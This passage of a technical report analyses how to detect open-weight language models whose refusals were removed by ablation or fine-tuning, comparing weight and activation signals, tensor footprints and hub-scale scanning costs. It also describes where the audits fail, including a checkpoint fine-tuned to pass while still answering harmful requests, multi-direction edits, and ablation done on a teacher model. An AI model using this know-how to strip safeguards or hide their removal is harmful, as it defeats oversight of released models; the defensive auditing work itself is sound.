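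Hurtado describes the activation gap as the more specific signal and the weight energy as the more sensitive one. This is true in the in-sample test with a cut-off of 0.5 for each signal, where the gap detects 63% of uncensored checkpoints with 14% false positives and the weight energy detects 90% with 22%. In the held-out test, the gap is more sensitive and the weight energy is more specific. The gap detects 83% with 27% false positives, and the weight energy detects 72% with 11%. An examiner who changes the thresholds therefore can't assume that the same signal will still be the more specific or the more sensitive one.

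### Comparison with the activation scanner

ρ was much better at finding uncensored checkpoints than either tier of the scanner. Detection was 0.83 for ρ, compared with 0.35 for Tier 1 and 0.42 for Tier 2. Hurtado attributes the improvement to using the original release as a reference, which ρ and Tier 2 do but Tier 1 does not.

The false positives complicate that explanation. Tier 1 wrongly flagged 6% of benign edits and Tier 2 flagged 20%. With a reference, the scanner caught a few more uncensored models but also wrongly flagged many more harmless ones. These figures give Tier 1 a balanced accuracy of about 0.65, slightly better than Tier 2's 0.61.

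The activation gap also uses 500 prompt pairs instead of the scanner's 16, averages over a band of layers instead of selecting one, and keeps the original release's direction when measuring the derivative. Hurtado didn't test these changes separately. Keeping the original direction probably matters a good deal, because Cao and colleagues found that weakened refusal shows more clearly along it than along a newly fitted one.

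*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) also reports that harmful prompts could still be distinguished by their activations in ablated Qwen models, and that base models separated them at least as well as instruction-tuned ones did. A test of absolute separation, like Tier 1, can therefore pass a model because of something it learned in pretraining. The study covered only Qwen models, but the ablated Gemma 2 9B that Messenger scanned also kept nearly all of its separation.

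### What the activation gap misses

The activation gap tends to miss two kinds of uncensored model. In the first, the publisher has removed refusal along several directions at once. A single averaged direction captures only part of this edit, so ρ can stay fairly high. The weight change is still concentrated, as Huang and colleagues found when they measured two-direction and three-direction edits.

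Reasoning models are also difficult to audit because, in some of them, whether the model refuses is determined during the chain of thought, after the audit reads the activations. Removing refusal from these models also leaves a concentrated weight change, so the combined score can still detect them. An examiner who relied on activations alone would have to measure them during the chain of thought, which Hurtado describes as an open problem.

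One of Hurtado's controls supports the weight signal less well than the paper suggests. The edit described earlier, at right angles to the refusal direction, produced the maximum E₁ while the model kept refusing. Hurtado notes that the combined score still catches this edit and takes this as evidence that the weight signal compensates for the activation gap. If the score is meant to show whether refusal is missing, however, flagging this model would be a false alarm. In the matching control, an edit along the measured direction made the model unsafe on 75% of prompts, and ρ fell to about zero.

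Methods newer than those in the test could be harder to detect. Young examined one that changes each matrix along 50 directions, which could leave E₁ close to the level of an ordinary fine-tune. Hurtado reports no results for this method. Its developer reports that direction-based ablation increasingly fails on newer models. Young found that it fails on some releases but not others, and where it fails, publishers have a reason to switch to the newer method.

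The weight signal's AUROC of 0.90 also may not hold for removal by fine-tuning. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate harmful from harmless fine-tunes with a baseline adapted from WeightWatch. The baseline's AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.66 in four settings. The comparison is indirect because they applied the baseline to different matrices and did not calculate E₁.

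### The four missed ablations

The combined score missed four uncensored checkpoints in-sample. Hurtado describes them as ordinary ablation variants whose two signals fall among those of the benign edits, but does not explain the overlap. None of the four was a multi-direction edit or a reasoning model.

The simplified account of ablation in the previous section suggests one. There, d was the original difference between the harmful and harmless averages, and d′ was what remained after the edit removed the component along r. Measured along the original difference, as ρ is, the remaining share of the gap is

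ρ = (d′·d) / ‖d‖² = ‖d′‖² / ‖d‖² = cos²(d, d′)

For the ablated Llama that Messenger scanned, the cosine at layer 13 was 0.55, which gives a ρ of 0.30. For the ablated Gemma, the cosine at layer 33 was 0.83, which gives a ρ of 0.69. A cut-off of 0.5 on the activation gap would therefore flag the Llama but not the Gemma, although both models complied with nearly every harmful request. The difference depends on how much of the original gap came from refusal rather than from the content of the prompts. Hurtado's closely matched pairs should reduce the effect of content, so these values are only illustrative.

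A plain ablation with a ρ of 0.69 would still have an E₁ near 1, so the sum could detect it. But some published ablations, including the rescaled ones that Huang and colleagues measured, don't have an E₁ near 1. An ablation with a low E₁ and a high ρ would look like a benign edit on both measures. Hurtado doesn't publish individual scores for the four, so it is unknown whether any of them fits this description.

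### Benign edits that look suspicious

The combined score flagged five benign edits in-sample: three of the 26 instruction fine-tunes (12%) and two of the nine merges (22%). Hurtado concludes that false positives concentrate in merges, which make the most aggressive low-rank changes of any benign edit in the set. The explanation is plausible, but two flagged merges are very little evidence. If five false positives fell at random among the 35 fine-tunes and merges, at least two would be merges about 38% of the time.

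Models with strengthened refusal would probably add to the false positives. The re-strengthened model described earlier had an E₁ of 1.0 despite refusing everything. Hurtado accepts that the reported rate is optimistic because the test included no such models. Because of this and the known errors, Hurtado recommends that the audit report both signals alongside its flag, and that a flag lead to manual review instead of automatic rejection.

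Rounding during quantisation lowers a plain ablation's E₁, so thresholds set on full-precision files might miss many quantised copies of ablated models.

### Untrustworthy references and informed publishers

The audit needs a reference that has not itself been ablated. Hurtado tested two ablated checkpoints against an ablated reference, and the audit missed both, with ρ at 0.69 and 0.73. The comparison worked as designed, but the checkpoints differed little from the reference. Hurtado therefore insists on proof of the reference's origin. A platform could also run the audit on the declared parent, though Hurtado did not test this.

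Hurtado also fine-tuned a checkpoint that passes the audit and still answers harmful requests. This was one small Qwen model, so it doesn't show how hard it would be to evade the audit with a larger model or another family. But it does mean the published error rates apply to checkpoints whose makers weren't trying to avoid detection. A pass is much weaker evidence when the publisher knows how the audit works and has a reason to defeat it. Ordinary training is less of a concern, because in six Qwen fine-tunes E₁ stayed high even as the models stopped refusing.

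Qwen3Guard classified the model's answers to all 20 harmful prompts in a separate test set as unsafe, so a short behavioural test would have caught the model even though both internal signals missed it.

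## Telling ablation from fine-tuning

A model that answers every harmful request may have lost its refusals through ablation, further training, or both. Identifying the method helps an examiner judge what the publisher intended, because ablation aimed at refusal is deliberate, while training on harmless data can weaken refusal by accident. The two methods change weights and activations differently, but their traces overlap more than the equation for ablation suggests.

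### What training does to the weights

Someone who trains an adapter freezes each original matrix W and learns two thin matrices, B and A. Apart from a constant scaling factor, their product is the weight difference:

ΔW = BA

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W and an adapter of rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, for a total of 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Every column of ΔW is a combination of B's 16 columns, so ΔW has at most 16 nonzero singular values. A low-rank change is therefore normal for an adapter and doesn't prove ablation.

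Ablation removes the same direction r from every matrix it edits, while an adapter has a separate B for each matrix. The adapter format does not require the B in layer 10 to point the same way as the B in layer 20, but training could still partly align them. Each training step changes a matrix in the direction that would move the residual stream towards the desired answer. Neighbouring layers add to the same stream, so their directions may be similar. If the training examples reward compliance, these directions could lie partly along r.

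A shared direction is therefore strong evidence of ablation but not proof. Huang and colleagues' score, which includes this check, separated 23 ablated models from 21 other derivatives. None of those 21 had its refusals removed, so the result doesn't show how a model trained to comply would score.

Harmful fine-tuning can also concentrate its changes in a few directions. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports training rank-16 adapters on up to 100 harmful examples in six models from four families. With 100 examples, refusal of harmful requests fell from at least 91% to at most 6%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two largest directions held about 60% of the squared change in an average matrix, compared with 12.5% if all 16 were equal, so the largest alone held at least half of that, or about 30%. Seven of the published ablations that Huang and colleagues measured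 had top shares below 47%, so the largest direction's share can't reliably separate the two methods.

Those leading directions matter for refusal. After short training runs on four models, deleting the top two from each matrix's update brought refusal back to between 76% and 100%. Deleting two random directions never brought it above 26%. Random directions also carry less of the update, though, so the comparison doesn't show that the top two are specific to refusal. Ordinary changes to the training weakened the effect in Llama. Deleting the top two recovered 74% of the original refusal rate instead of 99% when the adapter covered more matrices, and only 35% after longer training.

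Full fine-tuning can change every number in a matrix, but it usually makes small adjustments to existing directions. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the ten largest singular vectors of each trained matrix with all the singular vectors of the original. When they trained Llama 2 7B on code or mathematics with adapters, some of the largest vectors were unlike any in the original, and they called these intruder dimensions. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had them. Adapters still produced them at rank 256, but a rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics looked much like full fine-tuning.

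Ablation probably doesn't produce intruders either. Removing part of a matrix's output can't increase any of its singular values, so a new direction is unlikely to become one of the top singular vectors unless the publisher also rescales the matrix. An intruder therefore suggests an adapter, though Shuttleworth and colleagues did not test this reasoning. Finding none is only weak evidence against an adapter, because intruders appear only when an update is strong enough. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) predicts the necessary strength to within a factor of two in 82.2% of layers.

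Even full fine-tuning can leave a concentrated weight difference. The six Qwen models in which Hurtado found that E₁ stayed high were all full fine-tunes. This is compatible with Shuttleworth and colleagues' result, because a change can be small compared with the original matrix and still lie mostly along one direction. A high E₁ therefore doesn't prove ablation, even when the publisher used no adapter.

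### What training does to the activations

Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, removed refusal from Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in three ways: ablation, supervised fine-tuning on harmful requests with compliant answers, and reinforcement learning in which a judge model scored answers written by the model being trained. All six resulting models scored close to the maximum of 5 for harmfulness.

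They then measured the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along the original model's refusal direction, which is essentially Hurtado's ρ. Ablation nearly eliminated the gap, and reinforcement learning preserved much more of it than supervised fine-tuning did. They also tried to repair each model by restoring the original activation along that direction while the model ran. This brought back most refusals in the ablated models and some in the models trained by reinforcement learning, but had essentially no effect after supervised fine-tuning.

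Activation tests could therefore miss a derivative trained with reinforcement learning, because it could keep a large gap and still comply with harmful requests. The uncensored fine-tune DarkIdol similarly kept its class separation. Kabir and Tiganj did not measure how concentrated the weight changes were, so it is unclear whether E₁ would detect such a model.

Kabir and Tiganj's results for supervised fine-tuning may not apply to more careful training. Their fine-tuned Llama's score fell from 76.9% to 2.4% on a test of school mathematics and from 68.3% to zero on a coding test. They used a learning rate 100 times higher for supervised fine-tuning than for reinforcement learning, and trained each model only once. They acknowledge that the optimisation settings may explain part of the difference between methods.

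This probably also explains a disagreement about whether fine-tuned models still recognise harm. Kabir and Tiganj asked their models whether a request broke safety policy. The fine-tuned versions did badly, while those trained by reinforcement learning did about as well as the originals. The ablated Llama also did well, and the ablated Qwen did somewhat worse than its original. But Zhao and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning barely changed the internal representation of harm. A badly damaged model may fail to answer a question about harm even if its activations still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

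The classifier tests by Lee and colleagues support that explanation. They trained a classifier on each original model's activations and applied it unchanged after harmful fine-tuning. In 72 measurements across the six models, it still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.750 to 0.995. But in 49 of the 72 measurements, the original model's cut-off was at most 60% accurate, because the scores of harmful and harmless prompts had shifted together.

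If a derivative still recognises harmful prompts, that doesn't show whether its refusals were removed by ablation or fine-tuning. The three base models that Lee and colleagues tested had no safety training, yet they separated the same prompts with an AUROC of 0.907 to 0.944, almost as well as their instruction-tuned versions. A classifier that used only the words in each prompt reached about 0.84.

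The refusal direction is more informative. When Cao and colleagues found weakened refusal in a harmless fine-tune, the model had typically lost more than half of its separation along this direction.

Individual prompts might help distinguish this pattern from ablation. Ablation at full strength removes the component along r from every prompt, so harmful and harmless prompts should have nearly the same value, with little spread within either group. In Cao and colleagues' fine-tunes with weakened refusal, the average gap between the groups fell to 53% of its original size, but the spread grew by 30%. On a scale where the original model's harmless requests average 0 and its harmful ones average 1, the median position was 0.39 for requests that a fine-tuned model carried out and 0.62 for those it still refused.

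None of these studies tested that prediction on ablated and fine-tuned versions of the same model. Partial ablation would also leave some spread, and so would any difference between the direction the publisher removed and the one the examiner measured.

### Which tensors changed

A derivative's footprint, the list of tensors that differ from the original release, is a simpler kind of evidence. *Gemma 4 E4B*, published in July 2026 by Abliterlitics, an open-source project that analyses ablated models, compares 23 derivatives of a small Google reasoning model with the original, tensor by tensor. The project chose the derivatives for their popularity and recency. It also used a language model to judge each derivative's answers to 400 HarmBench requests. The original complied with 30.8% of these requests, including all 100 for copyrighted text.

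The original has 719 tensors, and 15 of the derivatives differ from it in between 21 and 152 of them. In 13 of these 15, the only changes are to matrices that write to the residual stream. One also has changes to the attention query and key matrices. The other has no changes to the attention matrices but differs in 152 tensors, mostly in the MLPs, including matrices that read from the residual stream.

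Few of these edits reached every layer. Four changed 34 tensors in 17 of the 42 layers, and another made two-thirds of its changes in the last third of the model. An examiner should therefore check every layer before calculating averages. E₁ is undefined for an unchanged matrix because its numerator and denominator are both zero, so the average has to leave those matrices out.

Four derivatives that Abliterlitics classes as full fine-tunes changed the same 294 tensors, which are the same seven matrices in each of the 42 layers. They were trained on different data, so the match probably reflects a default setting in training software. Full fine-tuning would normally change the embeddings and normalisation weights too, so these derivatives may instead be merged adapters.

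Some uploads were copies of others. Two derivatives with 84 changed tensors were bit-for-bit identical, and one publisher credited the other. Another pair, with 345 changed tensors, had a cosine of 0.99999, and neither publisher credited the other. Testing a detector on all 23 files would therefore count some edits twice. The identical files complied with 397 and 394 of the 400 requests, which shows how much behavioural results can vary by chance.

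Seven files lacked some attention tensors that the model's later layers don't need. Abliterlitics restored them from the original without changing how the models behaved, so a missing tensor can be a packaging error rather than an edit.

### Where footprints mislead

Two of the derivatives changed the same 381 tensors, more than half of the total. The first complied with 72.0% of the harmful requests, while the second complied with 30.8%, the same rate as the original model, although its publisher presented it as uncensored. The changes in the first were 7.5 times larger on average, but even in that derivative most of the 381 tensors had barely changed and a few had changed a great deal. Counting the changed tensors doesn't distinguish large changes from small ones, so an examiner also needs to record the size of each change.

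An examiner can also misread a narrow footprint. One publisher used the same kind of edit as ablation to target hedging, the tendency to give neutral, heavily qualified answers. The edit changed 40 tensors, all attention output matrices or MLP down-projections. The edited model complied with 134 of the 400 harmful requests, compared with 123 for the original. An examiner who saw only the footprint would probably have classed the edit as refusal removal. Comparing the edited direction with the refusal direction might have prevented that mistake, but Abliterlitics reports no such comparison for this model.

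### A check on a larger model

Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified* (August 2026) covers ten derivatives classed as ablations and two adapters. The model has 666 tensors, and the analysis includes the singular values of each change.

Five of the ten fitted the simple account of ablation. They had between 12 and 66 changed tensors, and the leading direction accounted for at least 96.6% of the squared change in an average matrix. Three others had between 60 and 144 changed tensors, but an average of eight to eleven directions were needed to account for 90% of the change, and the leading direction accounted for between 18.9% and 79.3%.

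The remaining two had much broader footprints than any targeted edit in the smaller model. One changed 329 tensors with an average leading share of 94.4%. That concentration suggests a targeted edit, although the footprint alone would suggest fine-tuning. The other changed 620 tensors with a share of 60.1%, and its publisher hasn't disclosed the method. Its classification as an ablation is uncertain, since Abliterlitics also describes it as resembling retraining.

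The number of changed tensors was also a poor guide to behaviour. An edit to 12 tensors removed more refusals than an edit to 144 tensors.

The ten edits had surprisingly little in common. Where two derivatives had changed the same matrix, the similarity between their edits was close to zero. If this similarity is the ordinary cosine between weight differences, the ablation equation shows what it implies. Suppose two publishers remove the directions r₁ and r₂ from the same matrix W, each scaled to length 1. Then

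cos(ΔW₁, ΔW₂) = (r₁·r₂) × cos(r₁ᵀW, r₂ᵀW)

If W carries roughly equal weight in every direction, both factors are about r₁·r₂, so the similarity is about (r₁·r₂)². For one of the plain ablations, the highest similarity to any other edit was 0.06, which would mean the removed directions had a cosine of about 0.24. That is lower than the cosines Joad and colleagues typically found between directions for different kinds of refusal.

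Real matrices are less uniform than the calculation assumes, and at least one publisher adjusted the direction before removing it. Still, an examiner shouldn't expect to recognise a new ablation by matching it against known ones.

The two adapters show that an edit's target tensors can remain identifiable after rounding has erased most of the edit. Their publisher also released versions merged into the full model, where the intended changes were less than 0.1% of the size of the weights. Rounding to the file's 16-bit format erased most of that change, but the merged files still differed from the original in exactly the 211 tensors that the adapters targeted. An unrounded rank-2 adapter would have all of the squared difference in the two leading directions. In the merged files, those directions held only 63.0% in one and 76.7% in the other, and the rest was rounding noise.

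Abliterlitics concluded that the merged files behave almost like the original, so it tested the adapters unmerged. With one adapter applied, the model complied with 79.5% of harmful requests, compared with 21.0% for the original, although the two tests may have used different reasoning settings. Rounding could also explain why the smaller model's derivative with 381 changed tensors kept its refusals. Its publisher named a similar training method, but Abliterlitics did not establish that rounding was the cause.

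The other adapter targeted only cybersecurity requests. It raised the overall compliance rate from 21.0% to 23.8%, but the model carried out 24 of 67 cybercrime requests, up from 7, so an overall rate can hide the removal of refusals in one category.

### Ablation and training in one file

Publishers often combine methods. If a publisher ablates a matrix and then trains it, and T is the change from training, the total difference from the original release is

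ΔW = −α r rᵀW + T

If T is spread over many directions, the squared sizes of the two parts roughly add. The earlier estimate for the size of an ablation was about 1.6% of the weights, and the measured difference for Nous-Hermes, a fine-tune of Llama 2, was about 2%. With those sizes, the ablated direction would hold 1.6² / (1.6² + 2²), or about 39%, of the squared change. Huang and colleagues found a slightly higher share, 42.9%, in a merged adapter with no refusal removal, so E₁ alone could fail to reveal the ablation.

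Hurtado's measure of ablation strength, δ, should survive training better. Substituting the combined change into its formula gives

δ = α − (rᵀT)·(rᵀW) / ‖rᵀW‖²

As long as training doesn't restore what the matrix originally wrote along r, the last term is small and δ stays close to α. The examiner has to know r, but can estimate it from any direction that the changes to different matrices share, without measuring the refusal direction separately. This method is based on a calculation and has not been tested. The closest measurement is Hurtado's comparison, described earlier, of an ablated Qwen3 model with its pretrained base, where the ablation still dominated the weight difference.

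Footprints are much less useful when a model has been both ablated and fine-tuned. Four Gemma 4 E4B derivatives had the same 294 changed tensors, but two complied with 34.5% and 40.0% of harmful requests, not far above the original's 30.8%, while the other two complied with about 95%. At least one of the two with high compliance was an ablated model that its publisher had then fine-tuned for role-play. The fine-tuning changed so many tensors that it hid the ablation's narrower footprint.

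A publisher can also use ablation without leaving signs of it in the final weights. The two Gemma 4 12B adapters were trained to imitate a teacher model whose refusals had been ablated. An examiner would find only signs of training, because the ablation was done on the teacher.

An ablated model whose refusals have been restored may lose them again after further training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes four ablated models that researchers retrained for safety and that lost this restored safety after fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations. On a benchmark where higher scores mean more harmful answers, one model's score rose from 0.09 to 0.83 and another's from 0.08 to 0.91. Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed at 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that further training may override the small adapter that restored safety,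 but they didn't test this. If that explanation is right, finding an ablation in a model that refuses is a reason to test it again after any further training.

### Comparing the traces

The table compares the main kinds of removal. "Derived" means that an entry follows from how the method works, "many" means measurements on at least ten derivatives, and "few" means measurements on two to nine. Entries based on one model are labelled as such.

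| Kind of removal | Rank of the change in each matrix | Direction shared between matrices | Tensors changed | Change in activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation of one direction | One (derived, many) | Yes, if the publisher uses the same direction throughout (derived, many) | Usually fewer than 90 of about 700 (many) | Gap along the refusal direction shrinks, by an amount that varies between models (derived, many) |
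| Ablation of several directions, or with rescaling | Two or more; eight to eleven directions for 90% of the change in some cases (few) | Yes in a controlled edit (one model), but not in one published case (one model) | 60 to 144 of 666 (few) | Gap can stay fairly large (few) |
| Adapter training | No more than the adapter's rank (derived); two directions held 60% of a harmful update (one model) | Not required (derived) | All the matrices the adapter targets, 211 of 666 in two cases (few) | Harmful requests move towards harmless ones at the end of the template (many) |
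| Full fine-tuning | Can be high (derived), but E₁ stayed high in six Qwen models (few) | Not required (derived) | Potentially all (derived) | Same movement, usually larger (many versions of two models) |
| Reinforcement learning | Not measured | Not measured | Potentially all (derived) | Much of the gap can remain (few) |
| Ablation followed by training | One direction within a broader change (derived) | Yes, unless training obscures it (derived) | Mostly those changed by training, 294 of 719 in one confirmed case (one model) | Not measured |

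The best evidence of ablation is a combination of three features: the edit changes many matrices along the same direction, that direction matches the refusal direction, and the edit subtracts the original matrices' output along it. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce all three by accident, so if an examiner finds them together, the publisher almost certainly meant to change how the model refuses.

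Traces of training are much weaker evidence of intent. In Cao and colleagues' experiments with seven chat models, 54 of 63 adapters trained on harmless instructions or code weakened refusal. Only three of 42 trained on mathematics or medical questions did, all for OLMo-2-13B.

Knowing whether a model was ablated or fine-tuned also helps an examiner choose what to measure next. If the weights look fine-tuned, activations at the end of the chat template are more informative than those at the end of the request. If the training may have included reinforcement learning, even a large activation gap offers little reassurance, so the examiner has to test the model's answers.

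Knowing which method was used may also help with repair. In the two model families Kabir and Tiganj studied, restoring one direction brought refusal back after ablation but not after supervised fine-tuning. Someone who only needs to know whether a derivative complies with harmful requests can test its behaviour without identifying the method.

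## What model hubs can do with these tests

A model hub is a site where people publish models for others to download. Hugging Face, the largest, holds more than 3 million models, and its moderators rely mostly on what publishers write and what users report. Hubs could scan weights and activations to check publishers' descriptions and find removals of safety behaviour that publishers haven't mentioned. But uncensored models are rare among uploads, so even a fairly accurate scan would produce many false alarms.

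### Originals and copies

10a Labs counted 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies on Hugging Face, made mostly by different people. At least 1,055 accounts produced originals. Of these, 61% produced only one, and only 24% also published copies. Copying is much more concentrated. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, and the largest, which takes requests from users, made 36%. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals.

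Producers also began publishing originals faster after a new tool automated ablation in late 2025. The rate rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

Copies remain online after a hub takes down the original, so the hub might instead remove the accounts that make them, but that may also have little effect. The second-largest such account, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected the data for its study. 10a Labs says the account's models persist as copies elsewhere, but doesn't say how many remain or whether Hugging Face or the owner removed the account.

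Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, searched five other hubs for the 11,598 Hugging Face models they had classed as uncensored. They found copies of 3,826 (33%), mostly on OpenCSG and ModelScope. Taking these models down from Hugging Face would not remove those copies.

Bans can also move models from one hub to another. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that after Civitai, a site for sharing AI models, announced in May 2025 that it would ban such models, users organised to download them and reupload them to Hugging Face.

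### Counting from names and metadata

These counts depend on what publishers write. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 43 terms that strongly suggest an uncensored model and 12 that do so only in context, including Chinese and Japanese terms. It also collected everything published by 15 known producers, for a total of 17,727 candidate repositories, each containing a model's files and description. GPT-5 then sorted them and rejected 30.3% as irrelevant.

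A search like this misses any model whose publisher avoids the usual words, unless the model comes from a known producer. About a fifth of the originals it found also had no metadata indicating the method.

Lin and colleagues tried to fill such gaps by using a model's relatives. One Mistral fine-tune had a card that did not mention safeguards, but it listed a training dataset known to contain harmful material. Their method has four steps:

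1. Build a graph of 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets, with an arrow from each parent to whatever someone made from it.
2. Turn each item's description and listed parents into a vector of 4,096 numbers.
3. Combine each item's vector with those of its neighbours in the graph.
4. Calculate from the result the probability that a model is uncensored.

The third step uses the formula

h′ᵥ = Σ αᵥᵤ W hᵤ

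Here hᵤ is the vector for a neighbour u of model v, W is a learned matrix, and αᵥᵤ is the learned weight given to that neighbour. The team trained the system on 1,218 uncensored models, 1,218 models with documented safety training and 171 datasets. In cross-validation, precision and recall were both about 98.9%. Matching keywords in the metadata gave 82.6% precision and 74.2% recall.

The labels came from model cards and a directory of uncensored models, so these scores don't show how well the method works when a card is misleading. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that concealed or misleading metadata limits the method. They also tested the answers of 106 models to 55 harmful prompts. The 84 models classed as uncensored answered 69.3% of the prompts without a refusal phrase, compared with 23.1% for the other 22.

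Their definition of "uncensored" also differs from that of 10a Labs, so the two studies' similar totals don't measure the same thing. Theirs covers any model without adequate safeguards, whether or not somebody removed them. The most downloaded model on their list, with about 20 million downloads, is the original Mistral 7B base model, and two of Mistral's own instruction-tuned releases are also in the top ten. A weight comparison would find no edit in any of these.

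### What a scan at upload could add

Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists scans for malware, exposed credentials and unsafe pickle files (pickle is a file format that can contain executable code). Hugging Face could also scan models for removed refusal.

Hubs could use the combined audit to check whether uploads are correctly labelled as uncensored. Suppose 1,000 uploads with that label included the same share of failed removals as Hurtado's sample (14 of 71), or about 197, and the audit kept its held-out rates of 90% detection and 11% false positives. It would leave about 255 uploads unflagged, of which about 175 would be failed removals and 80 would be uncensored models it had missed, so a hub couldn't correct a label on this evidence alone. The real result could be worse, because Hurtado's error rates exclude failed removals, which the audit might wrongly flag more often than other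 edits.

Scans could also find undeclared removals. Nobody knows how common these are, because both studies relied mainly on searches for particular names and terms. A hub could get a first estimate by scanning a random sample of derivatives, but it would also have to test the flagged models' answers. If 1% of the sample were uncensored, Hurtado's audit would flag nearly 12% of it, so most of the flagged models would be false positives.

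Rounding can hide an ablation in a quantised copy, so a hub could reuse the test result from the uncensored model that the copy's card names as its parent. The hub would first compare the copy with that parent instead of with the developer's release. If the difference is small and spread over all directions, as rounding errors are, the hub can apply the parent's result to the copy. One audit would then cover the parent and an average of 2.4 copies. If a card names no parent, lineage tests can suggest candidates.

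Copies would also inherit a false alarm on the original. Rounding can also partly undo an ablation, so an inherited label should state only that the copy comes from an edited model, not whether the copy still refuses.

### Compute and storage

Huang and colleagues' weight score takes up to 15 seconds per model, so scoring 10,000 uploads would take up to about 42 CPU-hours. Google's activation scanner takes up to 40 seconds per model, or up to about 111 GPU-hours for the same uploads. Testing the models' answers would take much longer. Lin and colleagues estimate that installing a model takes at least 10 minutes, so installing all 10,000 would take at least 1,667 hours before any testing began.

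Scanning the whole hub also looks feasible. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an outside researcher recently checked all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for malware. At 15 seconds each, comparing the weights in that many repositories would take about 13,600 CPU-hours, or just under six days on 100 machines. This estimate includes many repositories of image or speech models, which would not need comparing. But it leaves out the time needed to read the files, and very large models would take longer.

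Reading the files could take longer than the calculations. Faisal reports that 226,310 repositories in the GGUF format held 2.56 petabytes, an average of about 11 gigabytes each. At one gigabyte per second, reading them all would take about 30 days. But a weight test needs only part of each file. In Mistral 7B, the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream contain about 75 million numbers, or 151 megabytes at 16 bits each. Across five layers, these matrices total about 750 megabytes, roughly 5% of the model.

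Storing the leading singular vector of each of those matrices, across all 32 layers, would take about half a megabyte. Doing so for 3,471 original models of the same size would take under 2 gigabytes. A hub could compare new uploads with these stored vectors to recognise edits it has already examined.

Activation scans are harder to run on the largest models. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At 16 bits, its weights take up about 640 gigabytes. A weight comparison can load one matrix at a time, but an activation scan has to run the model through at least the layers it measures. A hub would therefore spend less if it compared weights first and ran activation scans on a smaller group of models.

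### How many flags would be right

Suppose a hub receives 10,000 uploads, of which 1%, or 100, are uncensored. A test that detects 93% of them, as Hurtado's audit did in-sample, flags 93. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, it produces 495 false alarms. Only 93 of the 588 flags are correct, so the precision is about 16%. The general formula is

precision = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

where p is the share of uploads that are uncensored, D is the detection rate and F is the false-positive rate.

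The 5% false-positive rate is an assumption, and the rates Hurtado measured for the audit are higher. The table shows the same calculation with the measured rates, keeping the share of uncensored uploads at 1%.

| Test | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 93% | 5% (assumed) | 93 | 495 | 16% |
| Hurtado's combined audit, in-sample | 93% | 14% | 93 | 1,386 | 6% |
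| Hurtado's combined audit, held-out | 90% | 11% | 90 | 1,089 | 8% |
| Google's scanner, Tier 1, held-out | 35% | 6% | 35 | 594 | 6% |
| Graph method of Lin and colleagues | 99% | 1.2% (inferred) | 99 | 119 | 45% |
| Keyword matching, tested by Lin and colleagues | nearly 100% (inferred) | 51% (inferred) | 100 | 5,049 | 2% |

Lin and colleagues' accuracy, precision and recall figures are consistent with each other only if precision and recall are averages over censored and uncensored models. For keyword matching, these averages imply either that it found nearly every uncensored model and wrongly flagged about half of the others, or that it found only about half of the uncensored models and made almost no false alarms. At least 71% of the uncensored models were in the test set because their publishers had tagged them as uncensored, so the second possibility is very unlikely. The false alarms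 may come from official model cards that mention harmful content in their disclaimers.

The graph method has the best precision in the table, but only because the test measures agreement with model cards. It would probably do much worse on undeclared removals, which are the main reason to scan weights.

Hurtado's false-positive rate is also uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 3%, which would give a precision of 23%, to 22%, which would give a precision of 4%. Even if Huang and colleagues' score gave no false alarms on the 21 unablated derivatives in their test, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 13%.

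A test's precision also depends on the share of uploads that are uncensored. 10a Labs' originals, copies and merges make up about 0.4% of the repositories in Faisal's count, although that count is more recent and includes models that don't process language. Lin and colleagues' 11,598 models are about 1.7% of the 700,000 language models they give for the hub, but that total is a year older than their sample. With Hurtado's held-out rates, precision would be about 3% if the share were 0.4% and 12% if it were 1.7%.

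If 1% of derivatives have had refusal or safety behaviour removed and a test detects 90% of them, the test would need a false-positive rate of 0.9% for half of its flags to be correct. Showing that it is this accurate would require testing about 330 benign derivatives with no false alarms. A hub could assemble that many far more easily than an academic team.

In the meantime, a hub could use a scan to choose which models to test further. The held-out audit would flag 1,179 of the 10,000 uploads. At 10 minutes each, installing only the flagged models would take about 197 hours, compared with 1,667 for all of them, but the hub would miss 10 of the 100 uncensored models.

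### What Hugging Face's rules cover

A model can lack refusals without breaking a hub's rules. ConductAtlas, a service that archives platforms' terms, quotes the relevant part of Hugging Face's content policy in *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. The policy restricts content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", and content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. An ablated model may write malware when asked, but that doesn't mean its publisher designed it for that purpose, and comparing weights can't establish the publisher's purpose.

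Hugging Face's content policy, dated April 2025, allows the company to remove content, disable access to it or suspend accounts, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. The company can also moderate other kinds of content as machine learning develops. ConductAtlas separately lists a milder option in the policy, which is to "unrank" content.

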